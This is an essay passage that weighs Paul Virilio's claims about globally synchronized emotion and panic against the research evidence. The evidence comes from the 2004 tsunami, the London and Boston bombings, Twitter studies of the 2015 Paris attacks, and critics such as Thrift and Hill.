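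Coverage of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was not live in the way Virilio's argument requires. The waves reached the coast of Aceh, in northern Sumatra, within about half an hour of the earthquake and Sri Lanka within about two hours. Most of the pictures that people remember came from tourists and residents with video cameras, and broadcasters showed them over the following hours and days. Aceh suffered most, but its pictures were slow to arrive, partly because a separatist war had kept foreign reporters out. The audience's reaction therefore grew over weeks, as the number of known dead rose.

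Viewers also felt differently from one another. More than 500 Swedes died, most of them on holiday in Thailand, and a viewer in Stockholm trying to reach a sister there was terrified, while a viewer in Chicago with nobody in the region was more likely to be shocked and sorry. The general feeling was compassion, and people gave so much money that after little more than a week Médecins Sans Frontières told donors it had enough for the tsunami and asked them to support its other work.

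Shared images do not always produce fear. Images of the 2001 attacks frightened viewers, but images of the 2004 tsunami on the same screens made them generous, so the technology cannot determine which emotion people feel. More likely, viewers become afraid when they think they could be next. An office worker in London could imagine a plane hitting her building, but not a wave from the Indian Ocean reaching it.

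Some of Virilio's argument survives. Compassion can be as hasty as fear, and donors gave heavily to tsunami relief but far less to help victims of the war in Congo, which was killing enormous numbers of people. Governments followed the public mood. The United States first offered 15 million dollars, then raised this to 350 million within days, after a United Nations official had complained that rich countries were stingy. This looks much like a democracy of emotion, and many people would say it worked fairly well. On 5 January 2005, ten days after the tsunami, Europeans kept three minutes' silence at noon. It must be one of the largest synchronized displays of feeling on record, but their governments had arranged it in advance.

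In the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the people who panicked were on the beaches, with no screen to warn them. Scientists at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii detected the earthquake within minutes, but the Indian Ocean had no warning system to alert the coasts. An instant warning would have given people in Sri Lanka more than an hour to walk uphill. Virilio treats the delay between an event and the news of it as a protection, but in this disaster people died because the news did not reach them in time.

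### From affects to an environment of fear

Virilio continued to count the tsunami as evidence. The phrase "globalization of affects" (affects being felt emotions) had appeared by October 2008 in an interview with *Le Monde*, which Armitage (2008) circulated in English translation in *Paul Virilio on the Financial Crisis*. Van Den Dooren reports the same idea in the 2004 book, a collective emotion that is "synchronized and globalized". In 2008, however, Virilio excluded opinions, an important change from 2002, when he had included both opinions and emotions. He now said that the world had entered an "instant and simultaneous globalisation of affects and fears". He gave the attacks of 2001, the tsunami and the financial crash as three instances, without remarking that people had felt different things about them.

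The financial crash fits Virilio's account best. He described a short technical phase, in which banks failed and shares fell, and then a hysterical one. The run on the British bank Northern Rock in September 2007 shows how pictures can produce such hysteria. Customers queued to take out their savings, television showed the queues, and more customers joined them. Each withdrawal weakened the bank and gave the next person a better reason to worry. This feedback was missing for the tsunami audience. But the people in the queue weren't acting by reflex. The state insured only part of larger deposits, so a customer who thought it over calmly might well have joined them. The run ended when the government promised to guarantee the savings.

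By 2010 Virilio was describing fear as an environment. He told Richard that earlier fears belonged to events with a place and an end, such as a war or a famine, but that the world itself had now become too small and too fast, and people lived inside their fear as they live in a climate. Dawes (2020), in *Paul Virilio and Media Theory*, calls fear and panic "environmental" emotions in Virilio's work. The title of his book with Richard also had a more political meaning. Virilio argued that states that could no longer offer much welfare were tempted to offer bodily safety instead, which gave them an interest in managing fear. He called this "civil deterrence", a state of fear that freezes social conflicts as nuclear deterrence had frozen the conflict between East and West.

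Virilio compared the condition to the German occupation of France, when fear had filled all of Nantes. Richard asked him whether this was an abuse of language, given how safe and prosperous most Westerners were. Greco (2013), reviewing the English translation, *The Administration of Fear*, also found the connection tenuous. The comparison explains what Virilio meant by an environment, because danger in wartime Nantes came from all sides, but it does not show that a French television viewer in 2010 was in a similar position.

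The same book introduces the "communism of affects", which rests on emotions that people share because they received the same signal. Virilio contrasts it with the old communism, which he says rested on interests that people shared as members of a class. He calls the new kind communism in private hands, since each person has the common feeling alone. Karatzogianni and Robinson, in *Virilio’s Parting Song*, develop this into a "hivemind" that can go insane, in which people increasingly feel what the system tells them to feel. They go further than Virilio, who allows in the original passage that synchronized emotion can work "for better or for worse" and cites the generosity that follows disasters as an example of the better.

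"Communism" is an odd name for this shared emotion. Dockers in two ports who want higher wages will still want them next month and can organize a strike, while viewers who wept at the same pictures may have nothing to do together once the pictures stop. Virilio is right that this is a weaker kind of community, but it is also a poor way to rule people, because its feelings fade so quickly.

His most concrete case of fear as an environment is France Télécom, where a wave of employee suicides had shocked the country. He blamed the suicides on instant communication and the constant pressure to move, citing a management programme called "Time to Move". The fear was real, but particular people had caused it. In 2019 a French court convicted the company's former chief executive and other managers of moral harassment over their campaign to drive out thousands of staff. Calling such fear an environment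 makes it harder to see that they could have stopped.

Virilio also concludes more in the interview than his argument supports. When he first explains the synchronization of emotion, he says that it creates the "theoretical possibility" of a generalized panic. Some thirty pages later, he speaks of a sudden globalization of affects in real time and says that the age of generalized panic has arrived, although nothing he tells Richard in between shows a whole population panicking.

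## Criticism and evidence since 2005

Critics have accused Virilio of claiming more than he could support since the book's English translation appeared in 2005. That year the geographer Nigel Thrift criticized the whole book in "Panicsville: Paul Virilio and the Esthetic of Disaster", published in the same issue of the journal *Cultural Politics* as an English version of "Democracy of Emotion". According to the blog post *Criticizing Paul Virilio*, which quotes the article at length, Thrift thought that almost everything Virilio said about the modern city needed serious qualification or outright retraction.

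### Exaggeration and missing evidence

Thrift accepted that a writer might exaggerate when overstating a trend that will vary from place to place, issuing a warning, or describing something that will prove only roughly true. He thought Virilio was doing none of these. Virilio exaggerated every time he returned to the subject, and Thrift found this systematic exaggeration "of more than mild concern".

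The charge fits Virilio's unqualified statement that the city is the greatest catastrophe of the twentieth century. It fits the closed city less well, because he called that a test and hoped it would be temporary. The word "systematic" is also a slight exaggeration.

Thrift also thought that Virilio had ignored the research. Social scientists had spent years observing how people used phones and computers, and Thrift wrote that their studies very often showed the "polar opposite" of what Virilio claimed. He cited a rule from Steve Woolgar's 2002 work, "the more virtual the more real", meaning that virtual technology can lead people to do more of the real activity it was supposed to replace. For instance, someone who starts emailing a colleague in another city may take the train to see her more often, whereas Virilio expected screens to make such journeys pointless.

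Virilio had little experience of using these technologies himself. He was rarely online and at times almost gave up watching television. The blogger, who had enjoyed some of his books, suspects that this kind of inexperience explains why French writers on technology so often overstate their case.

Thrift also criticized the idea that increasing speed causes things to happen, which he called an urban myth. A football score and a bomb warning reach a phone equally fast, but only the warning makes people leave the building, so speed cannot explain the difference. But Thrift goes too far if he means that speed never matters, since stock exchanges use trading halts to slow trading down.

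Kellner had already argued, in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, that Virilio's focus on war made him one-sided, even technophobic, and led him to overlook the democratic uses of new media. Even Armitage concedes that all Virilio's work relies on exaggeration, analogy and ellipsis.

### Hill's defence of overstatement

Hill (2020), in *Speed and Pessimism*, grants that these criticisms are "certainly viable" but thinks Virilio can be read more generously. Virilio called himself a "conceptual activist" who took things to excess and whose role was always to consider the worst. On Hill's reading, he made people look at the darkest possibility so that they would work to prevent it. Thrift had complained that Virilio's "relentless negativism" did not fit a politics of hope, and Hill replies that rejecting the worst is hopeful.

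Hill also quotes Virilio's explanation for the gaps in his arguments. Virilio compared his work to a staircase and said that once an idea seemed suggestive enough, he jumped to the next step "without bothering with the development".

Hill applies his reading to a recurring character in Virilio's books, the "terminal-man", who stays at home in front of his screens and prefers distant people to near ones. He compares this figure with the hikikomori, Japanese people who shut themselves away from society for six months or more. The Japanese Cabinet Office estimated in 2010 that there were about 700,000 of them. Western journalists often blame the internet and video games, but Hill points out that digital culture has no importance in either of the two studies he relies on.

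Hill therefore drops the idea that screens create recluses and keeps a smaller moral claim, that people can use a screen to avoid someone whose presence would make demands on them. For example, a man might text his condolences because he would rather not sit with the widow. This is a good point and probably true, but Hill reaches it by giving up the factual claim, which was the one Thrift had criticized.

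The defence works even less well for panic. A warning about the worst case still depends on facts about how it would happen. An electrician who warns of a fire can be useful even if no fire starts, but he has to be right about the wiring. Virilio's warning depends on his claim about instant images, and if that is mistaken, a government that believed him would guard against the wrong danger. Thrift had also considered and rejected the excuse that Virilio was only issuing a warning. In 2010 Virilio told Richard that the age of generalized panic had arrived, which weakens the defence further because it is a claim about the present.

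### What disaster researchers mean by panic

Virilio uses "panic" for almost any strong fear that many people share, but disaster researchers use the word more narrowly. In 1954 the American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli defined it as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight that is neither social nor rational. Running out of a burning cinema is not in itself panic in this sense, but shoving a neighbour aside to get out sooner is, and so is running long after reaching safety.

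By this definition, people can be extremely frightened without panicking. A survey showing that half a city slept badly after an attack would be evidence of distress, but it would not show whether anyone abandoned or trampled others.

The London bombings of 7 July 2005, in which four suicide bombers killed 52 people on three Underground trains and a bus, gave researchers a chance to look for panic in the narrow sense. *The nature of collective resilience* (John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher, 2009) compared how often selfish behaviour and help appeared in accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. Selfishness was rare and help was common, although many passengers thought they might still die.

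Professional rescuers took more than fifteen minutes to reach the survivors. In that time, passengers shared bottles of water, tied tourniquets, took off train doors together and filed out in an orderly way. Survivors told the researchers that being in the same danger had made strangers feel like a group. Shared fear seems to have given these passengers a reason to cooperate, whereas Virilio argues that it isolates people and reduces them to reflexes.

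The evidence comes from survivors who were willing to talk, and they may remember strangers who helped them more readily than those they pushed past. The passengers were also in dark tunnels with no live pictures, so their behaviour cannot refute a claim about television audiences. But it does count against the assumption that a frightened mass stops thinking about other people, which Virilio's argument depends on.

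The University of Sussex reported the team's conclusion that emergency services should treat a crowd as a resource and stop excluding people from their own protection. An official who expects panic is likely to exclude the crowd and withhold information that people could use.

An incident at Oxford Circus in London on 24 November 2017 came closer to what Virilio feared. After a scuffle on an Underground platform, people ran, and others ran when they saw them. Rumours of gunfire spread on social media, and a well-known singer sheltering in a department store told his millions of followers that there had been shots. The police found no evidence of gunfire. Running was understandable because London had suffered several attacks that year, but the fear did spread from person to person, and faster than accurate information. The panic affected a few streets for about an hour, while people following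 the news elsewhere stayed where they were.

### Distress at a distance

Virilio's argument is better supported if "panic" means distress. On 15 April 2013 two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured hundreds. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014), in *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings*, surveyed 4,675 American adults online between 29 April and 13 May, with representative samples of 846 people from Boston, 941 from New York and 2,888 from the rest of the country. They asked about symptoms of acute stress and how many hours a day each person had spent on coverage of the bombings in the week afterwards.

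People in New York, about 300 kilometres away, had similar symptom scores to people in Boston (estimated difference 0.43 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −2.36 to 3.23). Scores in the rest of the country were lower. People who had followed the coverage for six or more hours a day reported more acute stress than people who had been directly exposed to the bombings. Holman and colleagues adjusted this comparison for demographics, earlier exposure to collective stress, and mental health recorded before the bombings.

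This is good evidence for one of Virilio's oldest ideas, that a screen can override distance. But the researchers counted hours of exposure over a week, and included radio, newspapers and magazines along with television and social media. Someone who spends six hours a day on a bombing that lasted seconds is mostly seeing the same material again. The study is therefore better evidence about repetition than about real time, on which Virilio's theory depends.

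The study also cannot show that the coverage caused the stress. Silver told The Conversation that its conclusions were not causal, and that anxious people may have watched more to cope. Participants' earlier mental-health records reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a person with no history of anxiety can still become frightened first and then watch more coverage.

The same three researchers reviewed the later work in *It matters what you see* (2024). Some of it contradicts Virilio's claim that a constant supply of horror makes viewers indifferent. In the Boston and New York areas, people who had watched earlier disasters live, including the attacks of 2001 and the Sandy Hook school shooting, reported more stress after the marathon bombings. In a national sample that the researchers followed for several years, people who saw more coverage of one tragedy tended to become more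 distressed and more worried about the future. They then watched more, and suffered more, after the next one. This is bad for Virilio's claim about indifference but helps his claim that fear can become a lasting condition. (Viewers who have become indifferent may simply switch off, in which case a study of heavy viewing will tend to miss them.)

Distress was far from universal, however. After the attacks of 2001, which Virilio treated as the model of a synchronized shock, Holman and colleagues found acute stress symptoms in 17 per cent of a national sample of 2,729 people living outside New York City. Six months later, 6 per cent still had high levels of post-traumatic symptoms. Many of the others were surely frightened, since people can feel fear without developing symptoms. But most of a population that had seen the same pictures did not react as a common reflex would predict. A trauma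 researcher made a similar point about Boston in Zócalo Public Square, noting that only some heavy viewers developed symptoms.

The effects of media coverage of violence depend on who is watching as well as what they see. In June 2016 a gunman killed almost 50 people at Pulse, a gay nightclub in Orlando, on its Latin night. Five days later, respondents who identified as LGBTQ+ or Hispanic reported more acute stress, and those who identified as both reported more still. They had also followed more of the coverage, which explained part of the difference. After the Boston bombings, people who often saw bloody images had more symptoms and more fear of future terrorism six months later, even after researchers accounted for their total hours of coverage. According to *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, the link between coverage near the first anniversary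 and Boston residents' distress and sense of threat also depended on the emotional tone of that coverage, much of which was positive.

These results give some support to Adi Kuntsman, whom Dawes quotes in his overview of work on Virilio. Kuntsman objects to Virilio's habit of assuming that everyone experiences surveillance and acceleration in the same way, and asks who moves and who stays still. People may also experience fear differently. A gay man in Orlando and a retired couple in Nebraska could watch the same report at the same moment, but only the man would have reason to wonder whether it was safe to go out on Saturday.

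### Paris, November 2015

*Collective Emotions and Social Resilience in the Digital Traces* (Garcia and Rimé, 2019) comes closest to measuring the synchronization of emotion itself. It examines how Twitter users in France responded to the attacks of 13 November 2015, which killed 130 people in Paris and Saint-Denis. Garcia and Rimé identified 62,114 users who had posted about the attacks and collected almost 18 million tweets that these users posted from April 2015 to June 2016. They used software to count words for emotions such as anxiety, sadness and anger, then compared each day's share of these words with the usual share for that day of the week.

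Some of the results seem to fit Virilio's theory closely. Negative emotion rose sharply and stayed above normal for more than a week. Anxiety rose the most and peaked on the day of the attacks. The researchers were surprised that anger rose the least.

They also estimated how much of one day's score carried over to the next, which they call phi. If people had calmed down on their own, phi should have been close to zero. A clearly positive value suggests that people were keeping one another's feelings going, for instance by reading a frightened message and writing another. Phi was 0.62 for anxiety, so if the anxiety score had risen by 100 points and nothing new had happened, 62 would have remained the next day, 38 the day after and about 4 after a week.

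Such mutual influence would add the person-to-person spread of fear that Virilio's account lacks. But five days after the Paris attacks, police fought a long gun battle with suspects in Saint-Denis, and Brussels shut down that weekend over fears of a similar attack. The model allows for only one shock, so it may count some of the fear these events caused as fear that users passed to one another.

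The researchers also chose only users who had posted about the attacks. This left out people who heard the news and wrote nothing, so the study probably overstates how widely people in France shared the same feeling.

The same users' expressions of solidarity peaked the day after the attacks, when they wrote more about other people, about helping, and about liberty, equality and fraternity. Words about shared values faded much more slowly than those expressing anxiety. Their phi was 0.89, which would leave about 44 of an initial 100 points after a week. Some Parisians also used the hashtag #PorteOuverte ("open door") to offer their homes to strangers who could not get across the city.

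Garcia and Rimé then compared individual users. Among the 49,001 with enough tweets, those who had used more emotional words than usual in the first two weeks used more words about other people and about helping over the next three months. The researchers interpret this using the sociologist Émile Durkheim's theory that people who express strong emotions together become more attached to their group. The effects were small, though, and users chose whether to join in. The measure of "emotional synchronization" is also loose. It counts positive and negative words alike over two weeks, so two people could score highly while feeling opposite things on different days.

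Timing also varied from place to place in the British case. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Space-Time Surveillance of Negative Emotions after Consecutive Terrorist Attacks in London*, looked for unusual concentrations of fearful, sad and angry tweets after the attack of March 2017. They found one between Manchester and Birmingham three days after the attack, and one in London only after ten days. After another attack in June, attention faded quickly. This suggests that emotions can rise at different times in different places even when the news is national. However, their method detects places that stand out from the general pattern on a given day, so it would miss fear that rose equally everywhere at once, and it cannot rule out the kind of synchronization Virilio had in mind.

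Karatzogianni and Robinson take a much darker view of the response to the November 2015 attacks, calling it an "emotional orgy" during which the president obtained emergency powers because nobody in parliament or the judiciary dared to oppose him. They cite human-rights groups' reports of raids and arbitrary arrests that terrorized thousands of Muslims, and describe house arrests of dissidents and bans on demonstrations. The government kept renewing the powers until 2017, when President Macron ended the state of emergency but made many of the powers permanent.

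They overstate the silence only a little. The National Assembly voted by 551 to six on 19 November to extend the state of emergency for three months. More seriously, they don't measure the public's emotion. Their main evidence that people had stopped thinking clearly is that so few objected, but that is also what they want the emotion to explain.

The tweets partly fill this gap. The deputies voted six days after the attacks, while negative emotion was still above normal among the users Garcia and Rimé studied. The solidarity in the same tweets does not contradict the darker reading, because counting words does not show whom that solidarity includes. Someone who wrote about fraternity may have meant everyone in France or only people like himself, and a deputy could use the word in a speech supporting house arrest without trial. Garcia and Rimé say they do not know when collective emotion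 leads to broad solidarity and when intolerance of outsiders comes with it.

Shared emotion alone still cannot explain the emergency powers. In January 2015, after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, between four and five million people marched across France, but the government declared no state of emergency. In November the president announced one on the night of the attacks, before the public had had much time to react. Under a law of 1955, it could last only twelve days without parliament's approval, so the deputies had a deadline. British MPs had more time after the London bombings, which Karatzogianni and Robinson also describe as a time when the population seemed to lose its mind. Four months later, they voted down the government's plan to let police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge.

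The later renewals in France are the hardest to attribute to synchronized emotion, since most of the anxiety in the tweets had gone within a couple of weeks. Karatzogianni and Robinson accept that the delirium passed quickly, but say that by then it was too late to undo its effects. This is a better argument than Virilio's claim of a permanent panic, because a week of fear can do lasting damage if parliament votes during that week.
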